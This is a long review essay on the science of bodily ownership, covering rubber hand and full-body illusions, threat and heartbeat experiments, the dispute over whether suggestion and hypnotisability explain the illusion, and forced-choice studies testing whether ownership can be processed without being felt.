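*Projecting sensations to external objects* (Armel and Ramachandran, 2003) reports the first of these experiments. The experimenters tapped and stroked a participant's hidden hand while tapping and stroking either a rubber hand or the bare surface of a table in time with it. People reported that the touch seemed to come from the rubber hand or the table. When the experimenters then "injured" the object, participants' skin conductance rose strongly, although nothing had happened to the real hand. The response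 was weaker when the strokes had been out of step, or when participants could see their real hand during the stroking. Armel and Ramachandran argue from the effect of seeing the real hand that participants had not simply learned to associate the object with touch, since they could have learned that equally well with the hand in view.

The table result is surprising because, in other experiments, people did not accept a wooden block as their hand, and a box did not produce the threat response. One explanation is that ownership can extend further than those experiments suggest. Another is that skin conductance depends on felt touch. Someone who feels touch on a table and then sees the experimenter damage it at that spot may expect pain there without experiencing the table as part of their body. *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice* notes that participants in threat experiments do report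 anticipating pain. The protective view requires the response to depend on ownership, which the table result makes doubtful.

In 2007, Henrik Ehrsson, Katja Wiech and colleagues scanned people's brains while a needle approached the rubber hand. When participants were experiencing the illusion, the threat increased activity in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, areas linked to anxiety and to awareness of the body's internal state. The response was similar to when the needle approached their real hand, and it was larger in people who had reported stronger ownership of the rubber hand. This correlation is better evidence for the protective view than a simple difference between conditions, but it would also be expected if people first felt the hand was theirs and then feared for it.

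The threat response also appears for whole bodies and for extra limbs. In another 2007 study, Ehrsson gave participants the illusion of being behind their real bodies, then swung a hammer at where the illusory body seemed to be. Skin conductance rose more after synchronous touches than after alternating ones. In *The Illusion of Owning a Third Arm*, 44 participants experienced a rubber hand as an additional right hand. Synchronous brushing increased their response to a threat to the rubber hand but made no reliable difference when the threat was to the real one. The paper concludes that they had gained a hand without disowning any. On the protective view, the map would have gained a new part and kept the old ones.

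However, people are also alarmed by threats to bodies other than their own. Ma and Hommel (2013), in *The virtual-hand illusion*, start from a conflict in the literature. Some studies found emotional responses to an artificial hand only when people felt it was their own, but people also respond when they watch somebody else in danger. According to *Observing Virtual Arms that You Imagine Are Yours*, imagining that virtual arms are one's own is enough to raise the skin's response when something threatens them. Either imagining ownership produces some real sense of ownership, or the response doesn't require it. Skin conductance can show that people are alarmed, but not whether they are alarmed for their own body or for something else.

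### Protected things that nobody owns

The obvious objection to the protective view is that people protect many things besides their bodies. De Vignemont agrees that it would be "clearly untenable" to say that people own whatever they protect. Her hypothesis is only about what the map includes, so the view depends on whether we can tell which cases of protection involve the map.

Tools are the easier case for the protective view. A cook might take good care of a knife, but doesn't feel pain in it and won't flinch when it strikes the chopping board. People often use tools in ways they would never use their hands, such as stirring a fire with a poker. De Vignemont infers that tools are not normally on the protective body map. This gives the protective view an advantage over the agentive one, which needs a special condition to exclude tools.

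Children are a harder case, because parents will protect a child at the cost of their own safety but do not experience the child's arm as theirs. De Vignemont replies that there are different kinds of protection. Saving for retirement involves beliefs, plans and moral considerations, and at that level people can put someone else first. Backing away from a barking dog is more primitive, because perception leads almost directly to action. She thinks only the primitive kind depends on the map.

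This works for a parent who pays for a child's health insurance, but less well for one who snatches a child out of the path of a bicycle, which is also fast and done without deliberation. De Vignemont could say that the map's function is to represent only the parent's own body, so something else must protect the child, but that assumes what is at issue. A better answer would point to a difference in the response. People withdraw their own hand from a descending knife, but to protect a child's hand they reach out and put their own in danger. In the virtual reality experiment where a threat activated the motor cortex, as if the brain were preparing to withdraw the hand, the activity was stronger in people who reported more ownership. Preparation to withdraw the threatened part is therefore a more promising sign of ownership than general arousal, and it is easy to specify functionally.

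People also sometimes fail to protect their own bodies. A firefighter who enters a burning building still has a defensive response but decides to override it, so this case is no objection. People born without the ability to feel pain are a more serious test. They often burn or injure themselves, sometimes on purpose, although they can feel touch and know where their limbs are. De Vignemont thinks that their protective maps have not developed normally, and predicts that their sense of ownership should be impaired. One such patient compared his body to a car that someone gets into and uses, and that can be dented and repaired.

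This fits her prediction, but the remark is ambiguous. The patient said that the body isn't the person, which many people with ordinary sensation also believe. He did not say that his hands felt like someone else's. The remark leaves open that he neglected his hands but still experienced them as his own, which would make him a counterexample to the view.

Replying to a reader of *Mind the body (3) What is the experience of bodily ownership?*, de Vignemont suggests that people who cannot feel pain may have less confidence that their bodies are theirs, "and thus less urge to protect their body from harm". This explains weak protection by weak ownership. In her main account, however, ownership consists in awareness of the body's value, and people don't need to experience a hand as their own before it matters to them. Her comment was informal and she offers it as only one possible interpretation,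 but it shows how natural it is to explain protection by ownership. None of the threat experiments can distinguish the two explanations, because each changes ownership and protection together.

In the threat experiments, participants experience the rubber hand as their own during the stroking, before anything threatens it. The map must therefore change to include the hand in response to matching touches in a plausible place, which is the same evidence that the causal inference models use. This suggests that the two accounts are more complementary than competing. Causal inference could determine what the brain adds to the map, which could then determine the effects of that addition. Combining the accounts would also give a second reason why nobody experiences the ventriloquist's dummy as part of their own body, since the audience has no tendency to pull back when something threatens the dummy.

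### Sensing the body from within

Supporters of the living-body view think that defence against knives and dogs is a special case of a more basic task: keeping temperature, blood chemistry and many other quantities within the narrow limits an organism needs to survive. For this the brain relies on interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, most of which never becomes conscious. Anil Seth argues that the brain predicts these internal signals and acts to correct deviations from its predictions, and that the experience of being an embodied self is rooted in this process. Manos Tsakiris also makes interoception central to what he calls the "material me". He thinks it helps stabilise a sense of self that vision and touch can easily alter.

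In functional terms, a creature's own body is the one whose internal state it senses and keeps within the limits it needs to live. The creature comes to own a hand when its brain connects what it sees and touches with this regulated body. Seth and Tsakiris use this functional role to explain ownership but don't offer it as a complete definition. Seth doubts that the right information processing would produce the experience in something that wasn't alive, so for him it may matter what carries out the role.

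The best-known evidence comes from illusions that use the heartbeat instead of a brush. In 2013, Keisuke Suzuki, Seth and colleagues showed participants a virtual version of their hand that pulsed with colour, either in or out of time with their heartbeat. Ownership ratings and drift were both higher when the pulse matched. In the same year, Jane Aspell and colleagues extended the method to the whole body. Participants saw their own body from behind, surrounded by a flashing outline, and did not know that their heart was controlling the flashes. When the flashes matched their heartbeats, participants identified more with the body in front of them and felt that they were nearer to it. They also felt touches on their backs as shifted towards it.

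These experiments show that heartbeats can contribute to ownership even though people are barely aware of them. They don't show that regulating the body contributes to ownership, because neither experiment disturbed participants' internal state or gave their brains anything to correct. A causal inference model could treat the heartbeat as one more bodily signal. If a seen flash coincides with a felt or registered heartbeat, this is evidence that both come from one body, just as a matching brushstroke is.

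In 2011, Tsakiris and colleagues compared people who differed in how accurately they could count their own heartbeats. Those who were less accurate had a stronger rubber hand illusion, as one would expect if interoception keeps the sense of self stable. But heartbeat counting is a poor measure of interoception, because someone who knows their usual pulse can score well without feeling their heartbeat.

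De Vignemont objects more generally that internal sensations seem badly suited to telling people which body is theirs. Someone who needs water says "I am thirsty", without mentioning a body. Someone who notices their pulse says that their heart is beating fast, as if the heart were acting on its own. Ownership also requires a distinction between one's body and everything else, and the skin lies at that border while the heart and stomach lie far inside it. She concludes that interoception is of limited interest for ownership.

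The point about boundaries is the strongest of these. Interoception might explain why a creature has a body that matters to it, but it can't explain why people accept a rubber hand and reject a wooden block, since neither has a pulse. The point about language is weaker, because the living-body view mainly concerns processes that nobody notices, and we can learn little about those from how people talk about thirst.

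### Whether a disowned hand cools

In 2008, Lorimer Moseley and colleagues reported more direct evidence of a connection between ownership and regulation. Across six experiments, when people experienced the rubber hand as their own, the skin of their hidden real hand became slightly cooler. The other hand and the foot on the same side did not show this change. The researchers suggested that the brain regulates a limb less carefully after disowning it, and noted that some disorders that disturb ownership also disturb the temperature of a single limb.

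Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing the cooling of the real hand. In 2013, Marieke Rohde and colleagues found no cooling in two experiments in which a robot did the stroking. In a third experiment, a person did the stroking and the real hand cooled, but it also cooled after asynchronous stroking. Ownership depended on synchrony in all three experiments, so something about being stroked by a person, such as the pressure of the brush or the experimenter's presence, seems to have caused the cooling. In 2017, Alyanne de Haan and colleagues reported a series of experiments in which the illusion appeared but consistent cooling did not.

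A simpler reason to doubt the original explanation is that it assumes people disown their real hand when they adopt a rubber one, and most do not seem to. In the first experiment by Reader and colleagues, only 15 of 58 participants agreed that their real hand seemed to have disappeared, and the participants in *The Illusion of Owning a Third Arm* responded to threats to their real hand much as before. If people still own their real hand, there is no reason for the brain to stop keeping it warm.

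Even a reliable drop in temperature would only partly support the living-body view. It would show that a change in ownership can alter how the brain regulates a limb, but the view requires regulation to influence ownership. To test that, an experimenter would have to change the regulation first.

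## Whether the rubber hand illusion is perception or suggestion

Much of the evidence about ownership comes from experiments whose purpose is easy to guess. When an experimenter strokes a rubber hand in time with a participant's own hand, then asks whether the rubber hand felt like theirs, the participant can probably tell which answer is expected. The psychologist Martin Orne called such hints demand characteristics, and in 1962 defined them as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". Since 2020, a group at the University of Sussex that includes Peter Lush, Zoltan Dienes and Anil Seth has argued that demand characteristics could explain some or all of the rubber hand illusion.

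According to NeuroBanter's *What's up with the rubber hand illusion?* (2020), participants might respond to these cues by just saying what they think the experimenter wants to hear, or their experience might actually change to fit what the experiment seems to call for.

### What people expect to feel

Lush (2020), in *Collabra: Psychology*, described the rubber hand procedure to people who did not undergo it and asked what they would expect to feel. They expected the illusion after synchronous strokes but not after asynchronous ones, which is what experiments usually find. Reader (2022) repeated the study in a different form in *What Do Participants Expect to Experience in the Rubber Hand Illusion?* and again found higher expectations for synchronous strokes.

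This is a problem for the usual safeguard of comparing the two kinds of stroking. The comparison isolates the effect of timing only if nothing else changes, but people's expectations change along with the timing, as in a drug trial where the patients know who is taking the placebo. Measures that don't rely on people's descriptions of their experience have the same weakness. Lush, Seth and Dienes (2021), in *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures*, found that people can also predict the usual results for proprioceptive drift and skin conductance.

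The University of Sussex's *New paper points the finger at the Rubber Hand Illusion* presented the *Collabra* study as showing that the illusion is partly or entirely an effect of suggestion. That goes too far, because people can predict an experience without the prediction causing it. Most people could predict that touching a hot stove will hurt. They see and feel matching touches whenever something brushes their own hand, so if they can predict the illusion, they may just have a fair idea of how perception works.

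### Phenomenological control

The group's main evidence comes from differences between people. Hypnosis researchers measure how strongly people respond to suggestions, such as the suggestion that a mosquito has landed on their hand. Some people feel the mosquito and others feel nothing, and these differences are stable over time. A hypnotic induction strengthens responses by only about 10 per cent, so the Sussex group uses a more general term, phenomenological control, for the ability to change one's own experience to fit what a situation seems to require. People who do this feel that the experience is happening to them.

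Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, tested whether this ability predicts the rubber hand illusion. They gave 353 psychology students a hypnotisability test with ten suggestions, scored from 0 to 5, and the students averaged about 1.6. The students then had a minute of synchronous stroking and a minute of asynchronous stroking, in either order. After each, they rated Botvinick and Cohen's three illusion statements, two about touch and one about ownership, and a control statement that the rubber hand had started to look like their own, for example in its skin tone or freckles.

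Lush and colleagues had planned to manipulate expectations directly. They told 114 students that the illusion would be strongest with synchronous strokes and 115 that it would be strongest with a delay of about a third of a second. The other 124 got no such information. But the instructions did not reliably change what students expected, so the experiment could not test whether expectations cause the illusion.

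The usual illusion appeared. In the group without instructions, the average rating was 0.9 after synchronous strokes and −0.7 after asynchronous ones, and drift was 0.93 cm against 0.38 cm. The planned analysis tested whether the difference between the two conditions was larger in more hypnotisable students. For ratings, the estimated relationship was almost exactly zero, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest one. For drift, the evidence of a relationship was weak.

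Lush and colleagues then pooled all the students and analysed each condition separately, which they had not planned to do. The table shows how much each measure rose with each extra point of hypnotisability, and how much of the variation between students hypnotisability explains.

| Measure | After synchronous strokes | After asynchronous strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three illusion statements | 0.57 points (9%) | 0.70 points (9%) |
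| Rubber hand looks like one's own | 0.83 points (11%) | 0.87 points (12%) |
| Proprioceptive drift | 0.58 cm (2%) | 0.02 cm (under 1%) |

Hypnotisability correlates with illusion ratings about as strongly as a single item on a hypnosis scale correlates with the whole scale, so statistically the rubber hand illusion looks much like another hypnotic suggestion. Among 404 other people, hypnotisability also explained about 7 per cent of the variation in how often they felt pain themselves while watching videos of injuries and injections.

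### Two analyses of the same students

Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, reanalysed these data and reached the opposite conclusion. They defined the illusion as each student's rating after synchronous strokes minus their rating after asynchronous strokes. Among all 353 students, this difference had almost no correlation with hypnotisability (−0.07), and the data were 5.7 times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was one. Even the least hypnotisable quarter of the students gave clearly higher ratings after synchronous strokes. Ehrsson and colleagues infer that hypnotisability raises ratings in general, including those of the statement about freckles, and has no special connection with the illusion.

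In *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, Slater and Ehrsson point out that the Sussex paper reported the slopes of its regression lines but not their starting points. For a student with hypnotisability score *h*, the lines are:

synchronous rating = 0.33 + 0.58*h*

asynchronous rating = −1.47 + 0.68*h*

At a score of zero, the predicted rating is 0.33 with synchrony and −1.47 without it, a gap of 1.80. At 2.64, a score that only one student in ten exceeded, the ratings are 1.86 and 0.33, a gap of 1.54. Synchrony therefore makes a similar difference at both scores. Fiorio, Modenese and Cesari (2020) found the same pattern in *The rubber hand illusion in hypnosis provides new insights*, which compared 21 highly hypnotisable people with 19 who were hard to hypnotise. The highly hypnotisable group reported more ownership overall, but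 synchrony affected both groups about equally.

Slater and Ehrsson conclude that the stimulation matters two to three times as much as the other factors. They base this partly on comparing the effect of switching from asynchronous to synchronous strokes with that of gaining one point of hypnotisability, but that ratio depends on the units of the scale. A comparison less favourable to their conclusion is that, on their fitted lines, someone who scores 2.64 for hypnotisability is predicted to give the same rating after *asynchronous* strokes as someone who scores zero gives after synchronous ones. A better argument is that leaving the stimulation out of their model makes its predictions about three times worse than leaving out hypnotisability does.

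Lush and Seth (2022), in *Reply to: No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, accept that the difference in ratings between synchronous and asynchronous stroking is unrelated to hypnotisability, but they explain this by students' expectations. Students expected a stronger effect from synchronous stroking, and the most hypnotisable did not expect a larger difference than the others. A hypnotisable student could meet this expectation by having the experience, and a less hypnotisable one by choosing a higher number. Their ratings would then differ between conditions by the same amount, although only the hypnotisable student had the experience.

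This reply also weakens Slater and Ehrsson's finding that expectations add almost nothing to their model. The influence of an expectation can be separated out in the model only if some students hold it more strongly than others. If they all hold it equally, its influence is included in the estimated effect of synchrony. The two groups agree on the numbers, but Ehrsson's group attributes that effect to the senses alone, while Lush's group attributes it to the senses combined with a shared expectation.

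Lush and Seth's explanation has problems of its own. It requires dishonest or careless answers from some students to produce about the same gap as real changes of experience in others, at every level of hypnotisability. It also fits the asynchronous ratings poorly. Students expected little or no illusion in that condition, so those who are good at matching their experience to their expectations should have felt little, but more hypnotisable students gave *higher* ratings. Slater and Ehrsson found that students' expectations did not predict these ratings. A general readiness to imagine things, or to agree with odd statements, seems to explain them better than phenomenological control does.

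Ehrsson and colleagues also overreach when they argue that the illusion resists suggestion because the instructions did not change it. We can't learn much about the effect of expectations from instructions that fail to change them. The averages do slightly support their argument. Students told to expect more from the delayed strokes expected a gap of 0.7 points between the conditions, compared with 1.3 in the group without instructions, and the illusion was no smaller. But this comparison was not the planned test, which was inconclusive.

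### What agreement with a statement shows

Most of these calculations use the average of three statements, only one of which is about ownership. *Serious Problems With Interpreting Rubber Hand “Illusion” Experiments* (Roseboom and Lush, 2022) uses real participants' data to simulate typical studies, and criticises the standard practice of treating agreement with such statements as a measure of ownership.

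The 353 students illustrate the problem. After synchronous strokes, their average ratings were 1.9 and 1.2 for the two touch statements but only 0.7 for ownership. The average of all three, about 1.3, is above 1, the lowest rating that counts as agreement, but the ownership rating alone is below it. Lush and Seth calculate that the predicted ownership rating reaches 1 only in students who score above 2 for hypnotisability, the top 31 per cent. If we extend their line to a score of zero, the prediction is about −0.5, or mild disagreement.

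So when Ehrsson and colleagues report that even the least hypnotisable students affirmed the illusion, those students may mostly have been agreeing with the statements about felt touch. Synchrony probably did raise their ownership ratings, because the difference between the synchronous and asynchronous conditions was unrelated to hypnotisability when each statement was analysed separately. But their ratings may only have moved from firm to mild disagreement, and it isn't clear what experience, if any, that change reflects.

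Ownership ratings also seem to depend more on hypnotisability than touch ratings do. The slope is 0.76 for ownership and 0.57 for the average of the three statements, which implies about 0.5 for the two touch statements. The uncertainty is large enough that the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, suggestion has less influence on where people feel the touch than on whether they call the hand theirs.

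Lush and Seth also report that, on average, students agreed with the ownership statement only if they had the asynchronous strokes first, and so had already read the questionnaire before the illusion began. They may have learned from it what they were expected to feel, although the synchronous strokes could also have been more striking after the asynchronous ones. The questionnaire's wording can't fully explain reports of ownership, since most of Botvinick and Cohen's ten participants described it without prompting.

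### Whether finer tasks escape the objection

Ehrsson and colleagues think experiments with small changes in timing avoid the problem. If the delay grew in small steps, participants would find it hard to guess where the illusion should end. Yet it ends at about the delay at which neurons that respond to both sight and touch stop combining the two. In the forced-choice task from *Which hand is mine?*, participants choose which of two rubber hands feels more like their own, and the delays can differ by only tens of milliseconds. Because participants always have to pick one hand, a tendency to agree with statements can't influence the result.

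Lush and Seth see no reason why forced-choice tasks should be more resistant to demand characteristics, though they acknowledge that nobody had tested this. Suggestion would most plausibly influence these tasks by leading participants to replace a hard question with an easier one. Someone who can't tell which hand feels more like theirs might choose the one whose touches seem to match better, because they know that matching is supposed to matter. A reviewer of *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership* similarly objected that answers in its yes-or-no task might come from general reasoning about how asynchrony ought to affect ownership.

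Most researchers wrongly guessed the direction of visual noise's effect in that study, which is evidence against a simple version of this objection. But participants could produce the effect without predicting it if they judged ownership by how well the taps seemed to match. Noise makes a delay harder to notice, so they would say "mine" more often.

Forced-choice tasks rule out the crudest explanations, such as a wish to please or a habit of agreeing, but they don't prove that the chosen hand feels owned. They do limit what suggestion could explain, because participants can't consistently favour the hand on which the touches they see are 50 milliseconds closer in time to those they feel unless their brains compare sight and touch that precisely. Even if suggestion explained every report of ownership, an explanation of these choices would still have to include much of the processing that causal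 inference models describe. The dispute would then be about whether a match between the senses makes the hand feel like one's own or only cues participants to what they are supposed to feel.

Physiological measures are less decisive than they appear, because hypnotic suggestion can change skin conductance, and suggested pain produces brain activity similar to that of physical pain. Slater and Ehrsson object that participants don't know which brain areas the illusion should activate and could not activate them selectively even if they did. But participants who produced the experience would also produce the associated brain activity, without having to target a brain area. Better evidence comes from effects that are hard to predict and don't involve judging ownership, such as changes in how strong one's own touch feels during the illusion. In their 2022 reply, Lush and Seth could say only that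 demand characteristics might influence some of these other measures.

The most direct test would be to suggest the opposite of the usual illusion. *Reversing the rubber hand illusion with demand characteristics and phenomenological control*, a preregistered study from 2025 whose abstract has blanks in place of results, is designed to do this with participants from the top 10 per cent for phenomenological control. They first undergo the ordinary procedure, then repeat it after a suggestion that reverses the usual effect of synchrony. If synchronous strokes still produce the stronger illusion, it will be hard to argue that suggestion is the main cause in people with much less of this ability. A reversal would show that suggestion can override timing in very suggestible people, but it wouldn't show what causes the illusion in everyone else.

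### People who respond to mismatched touch

A study by Willis Klein and colleagues raises the same problem with a different personality trait, self-concept clarity, which is the extent to which people's beliefs about themselves are clear, consistent and stable. Someone with low clarity would agree, for example, that their beliefs about themselves often conflict. The study, described in McGill University's *What an illusion involving a fake hand can tell us* (2026), examined this trait in 77 people who had undergone the rubber hand illusion. People with a less clear self-concept reported more embodiment of the rubber hand even when the strokes were out of step. Jennifer Bartz, the senior researcher, suggests that they have "a more malleable kind of bodily self".

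Klein's study was a replication of *Self-Concept Clarity and the Bodily Self* (Krol, Thériault and colleagues, 2019), which tested 80 people with two minutes of synchronous stroking and two minutes of asynchronous stroking, delayed by half a second. For each point lower that people scored on a five-point scale of self-concept clarity, they rated the illusion 0.34 points higher on average after asynchronous strokes. Self-concept clarity did not reliably predict ratings after synchronous strokes, which Krol and colleagues attributed to the illusion being strong in nearly everyone. But the two relationships did not differ reliably from each other, so the result did not show that the relationship was limited to asynchronous stroking. In Klein's data, it appeared in both conditions, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Toggling Embodied Cognition via the Rubber Hand Illusion*.

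As with hypnotisability, a trait predicts ratings whether or not the touches match. This could mean that some people come to feel that a rubber hand is theirs on weaker evidence, or that they agree with statements on weaker evidence. Krol and colleagues cite research in which people with a weak sense of self were more likely to accept false, generic descriptions of their personality. Such people might also agree that a rubber hand seemed to belong to them. The ten statements that Krol and colleagues averaged were all about embodiment, so their score can't separate these possibilities. It would help to measure self-concept clarity, hypnotisability and agreement with unrelated statements in the same people.

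### What would follow for ownership

If Ehrsson's group is right, the rubber hand illusion shows how binding leads to relocation and self-attribution. If suggestion explains the reports, the illusion instead shows that self-attribution can begin with a participant's idea of what the experiment is for. Experiments on posture, distance and appearance might then reveal what people find believable in a hand, not how the brain identifies one. The high prior in the causal inference model might also reflect what people find believable.

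A functional specification would still be possible if the illusion were due to suggestion, because an expectation can be one of the causes of a state. But the specification would be less useful for the features that come before self-attribution. The present evidence probably best supports a mixed account, in which matching touch causes much of the relocation of sensation and suggestibility has more influence on whether people describe the hand as theirs. The claim about suggestibility rests on the difference in slopes, which is only tentative.

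If suggestion produces the illusion, Peacocke's argument from people who feel that the rubber hand is theirs while knowing that it isn't would also be weaker. Suggestion can produce experiences that conflict with belief, as when someone feels a suggested mosquito while knowing that there isn't one. But a suggested feeling of ownership wouldn't show that perceiving one's own hand normally includes an experience of ownership.

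This doesn't mean that participants are pretending. Lush and colleagues, like most hypnosis researchers, think that experiences produced by phenomenological control are genuine. Highly hypnotisable people behave differently from people who are only acting hypnotised, and some patients have had surgery under hypnotic suggestion without apparent pain. A suggested feeling of ownership could therefore be real. But participants would be producing whatever they took "my hand" to mean, which might be a tingle for one person, a vivid image for another and a sense of control for a third. Their agreement with the same statement would then be poor evidence that they share a single feeling of mineness.

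## Whether ownership is processed without being felt

If suggestion explains the rubber hand illusion, people report ownership without the processing that is supposed to produce it. The reverse might also happen, with a person's brain treating a hand as part of the body while the person feels no ownership of it. Some visual processing seems to happen without awareness, since people who say they saw nothing can often guess better than chance what an experimenter flashed in front of them. Many researchers assume the same is true of the body. The assumption goes back at least to early work on the body schema, which the brain was thought to build partly outside awareness.

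If ownership can be processed without being felt, researchers could test a functional specification separately from feeling. They would look for cases where the processing of a hand has the right causes and effects but the person doesn't feel that the hand is theirs. Such cases would show that functional and phenomenal ownership are different. If ownership is never processed without being felt, the feeling may be the processing itself, or the two may be distinct but always occur together.

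A person might feel that a rubber hand is theirs because of a brushstroke they never consciously saw. In that case an input to ownership is unconscious, but the person still feels ownership. For ownership itself to be processed without being felt, the brain would have to treat the hand as the person's own in other ways while the person felt no ownership at all. Most of the experiments usually cited for unconscious ownership are about unconscious inputs.

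### A choice between two hands

In *Conscious awareness, sensory integration, and evidence accumulation in bodily self-perception*, Lanfranco, Katyal and colleagues (2025) looked for unfelt ownership and expected to find it. They hypothesized that people's choices between two rubber hands would respond to smaller delays than their reports of awareness would.

Each participant looked at two identical rubber right hands, 5 cm apart, with their own right hand hidden on a lower level. Robot arms tapped all three hands six times in 12 seconds. The taps on one rubber hand were in time with those on the real hand, while the taps on the other were out of step by 18, 31, 52, 88 or 150 milliseconds. Participants then chose the rubber hand that felt more like their own and rated that feeling of ownership as unclear, vague or clear. Between trials they wiggled their fingers to break the illusion. Thirty-two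 people completed 300 trials each.

The researchers calculated d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity, from the choices. Suppose someone picks the hand on the right in 70 per cent of trials when its taps are synchronous, and in 30 per cent when they are not. A wider gap between these rates gives a higher d′, and guessing gives a d′ of zero. A habit of picking the right-hand side raises both rates, so it does not count as sensitivity.

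A second measure, meta-d′, shows how well the clarity ratings separate correct choices (those of the synchronous hand) from wrong ones. Two people who both choose correctly three times out of four might have the same d′. But if one says "clear" mainly after correct choices, and the other says it equally often after correct and wrong ones, the second has a meta-d′ of zero. The two measures use the same units, so researchers can divide meta-d′ by d′. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information that guided the choices, and a ratio of 0 means they reflect none of it.

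If some ownership processing were unconscious, d′ should be above zero at some short delay where meta-d′ is not, or the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ should change as the task gets harder. Lanfranco and colleagues found neither pattern. Choices and ratings were both at chance at 18 ms and both above chance at 31 ms. The ratio stayed at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, and the data were about six times as likely if the ratio was constant across delays as if it varied.

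A ratio below 1 means some of the information behind the choices did not show up in the ratings. Lanfranco and colleagues do not count this as evidence of unconscious processing, because people may also use a rating scale inconsistently. The wording of the question could also lower the ratio. Participants rated how clearly they owned the chosen hand, not how clearly the two hands differed, so someone who felt that both hands were their own could sincerely answer "clear" after picking the wrong one.

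Choices and ratings agree less closely than they seem to. At 31 ms, the effect was larger for choices (0.85 standard deviations above chance) than for ratings (0.5). The experiment also included no delays between 18 and 31 ms, so the results would have looked the same if choices became sensitive at 20 ms and ratings only at 30. Lanfranco and colleagues recommend testing this range with robots that can time taps to the millisecond. The ratio at 18 ms means little because it divides by d′, which was close to zero there, making the result unstable.

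### Rotated hands and wooden blocks

Participants could have chosen correctly without feeling any ownership, by picking the hand whose taps matched. To check this, Lanfranco and colleagues ran the experiment with another 32 people and turned both rubber hands 90 degrees clockwise, which normally abolishes the illusion. Choices were at chance at every delay, and participants overwhelmingly rated the feeling as unclear.

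In a second control experiment, 32 people saw two wooden blocks instead of hands. They judged which block the robot was tapping in time with the taps on their real hand, then rated how clearly simultaneous the taps seemed. The table shows which measures were reliably above chance in this experiment and in the original one.

| Delay | Choice of hand | Clarity of ownership | Choice of block | Clarity of simultaneity |
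|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 ms | No | No | Yes | No |
| 31 ms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 52 ms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, barely |
| 88 ms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 150 ms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, narrowly |

With the blocks, people could detect a mismatch of only 18 ms between sight and touch, but their ratings hardly reflected whether they were right. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was also lower than in the ownership task. Lanfranco and colleagues conclude that awareness has privileged access to ownership, but not to matches between sight and touch in general.

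This conclusion is plausible but not secure. The control changed both the objects and the question, so either could explain the difference. People might rate simultaneity equally well on rubber hands, or they might have the same difficulty rating other properties of the hands. Oddly, the simultaneity ratings also did not reliably reflect accuracy at 150 ms, when people chose most accurately. This suggests that the ratings were noisy, not that the information was unavailable to awareness.

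### As the illusion builds up

The illusion takes several touches to develop, so awareness might lag behind ownership at first. In a second experiment, Lanfranco and colleagues gave 44 people three, six or nine taps before asking for a choice. Both d′ and meta-d′ rose with the number of taps, and they again found no evidence that the ratio between the two measures changed.

In their third experiment, the robots tapped for up to 30 seconds, and participants responded as soon as one hand felt more like their own than the other. They then quickly rated how clear the feeling was. The researchers used a drift diffusion model to analyse the response times of 65 people. The model treats a decision as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary, and a faster build-up gives quicker answers with fewer mistakes. (The "drift" is the speed of this build-up and is unrelated to proprioceptive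 drift.) Evidence for the synchronous hand built up faster when the other hand was further out of step.

The model also estimates how fast evidence accumulates for the clarity rating, based on the time between the choice and the rating. Dividing this rate by the rate for the choice gives another measure of how much information reaches awareness. This ratio did not differ reliably between delays, though a software problem left only 41 people for the analysis. Lanfranco and colleagues describe the two kinds of evidence as accumulating at equivalent rates, but a constant ratio would show only that the rates change in proportion to each other.

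In all three experiments, the rating came after the choice. A participant who had just chosen quickly and easily might take this as a sign that the feeling had been clear. Ratings and choices would then agree even if the ratings added no information about what the participant felt while the robots were tapping.

### Whether the choice is independent of the feeling

In experiments on unconscious vision, participants usually answer a question about the world, such as whether a line tilted left or right. The question has a correct answer whatever they experienced, so correct guesses can be evidence of processing they were unaware of. Lanfranco and colleagues instead asked which of two hands *felt* more like the participant's own. Neither hand was theirs, so the "correct" answer was only the one the theory predicts. Participants who follow the instruction consult a feeling to choose a hand, then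 consult it again to rate its clarity, so the choice and the rating are likely to be related.

The results with the rotated hands strengthen this objection. People could tell which taps matched with the wooden blocks, so they presumably could have with the rotated hands too. But their choices with the rotated hands were at chance, apparently because neither hand felt like theirs and they did not fall back on timing. This is good evidence that they followed the instructions, but it also suggests that their choices reported felt ownership, and so would not have revealed ownership they did not feel.

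Participants had to choose a hand even when they felt no difference, so an unfelt difference could have influenced their choices, as it does when people guess correctly about things they say they cannot see. Their ratings would then have been unrelated to whether they were right. Lanfranco and colleagues found no clear sign of this, which still supports one of their more modest conclusions, that people in earlier forced-choice experiments were probably reporting what they felt and not making lucky guesses.

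The choice of participants also limits what the experiments could find. Lanfranco and colleagues included only people who clearly experienced the illusion in an initial test. They kept 32 of 38 volunteers in the first experiment, 44 of 53 in the second and 75 of 99 in the third. This excluded anyone who saw and felt matching touches but reported no ownership, and those are the obvious people to test for ownership that is processed without being felt.

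Participants may have felt some ownership in nearly every trial of the main experiments. One rubber hand was always synchronous, and the other was never more than 150 ms out of step. With the average values of the model by Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma, the illusion still occurs about 83 per cent of the time at that delay. They were therefore probably comparing two hands that both felt somewhat like theirs. So the experiments tested whether a difference in ownership can go unfelt, which is a narrower question than whether ownership can exist without any feeling of ownership.

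### Broadcasting

Lanfranco and colleagues suggest two reasons why ownership might always be conscious. First, ownership concerns the self, and continuous awareness of one's own body may matter more for survival than continuous awareness of anything outside it. Second, ownership is complicated to compute. It depends on the timing of touches, the position of the hand and sometimes temperature and pain, so several distant brain areas have to work together.

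The second explanation draws on global neuronal workspace theory, an influential theory of consciousness. According to this theory, information becomes conscious when it is strong enough to "ignite" a widespread network, which then broadcasts it throughout the brain. A weak signal can affect behaviour without being broadcast. Lanfranco and colleagues propose that the processing behind ownership is so extensive that it has already passed the threshold for broadcasting. If so, the brain would not process whose hand it was without the person becoming aware of it.

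This explanation is functional. Whether information has been broadcast depends on which systems receive it and what they can do with it, and a functional specification could include both. If the theory is right about consciousness, felt ownership consists in the broadcasting of information about ownership, which explains why the feeling and the processing go together.

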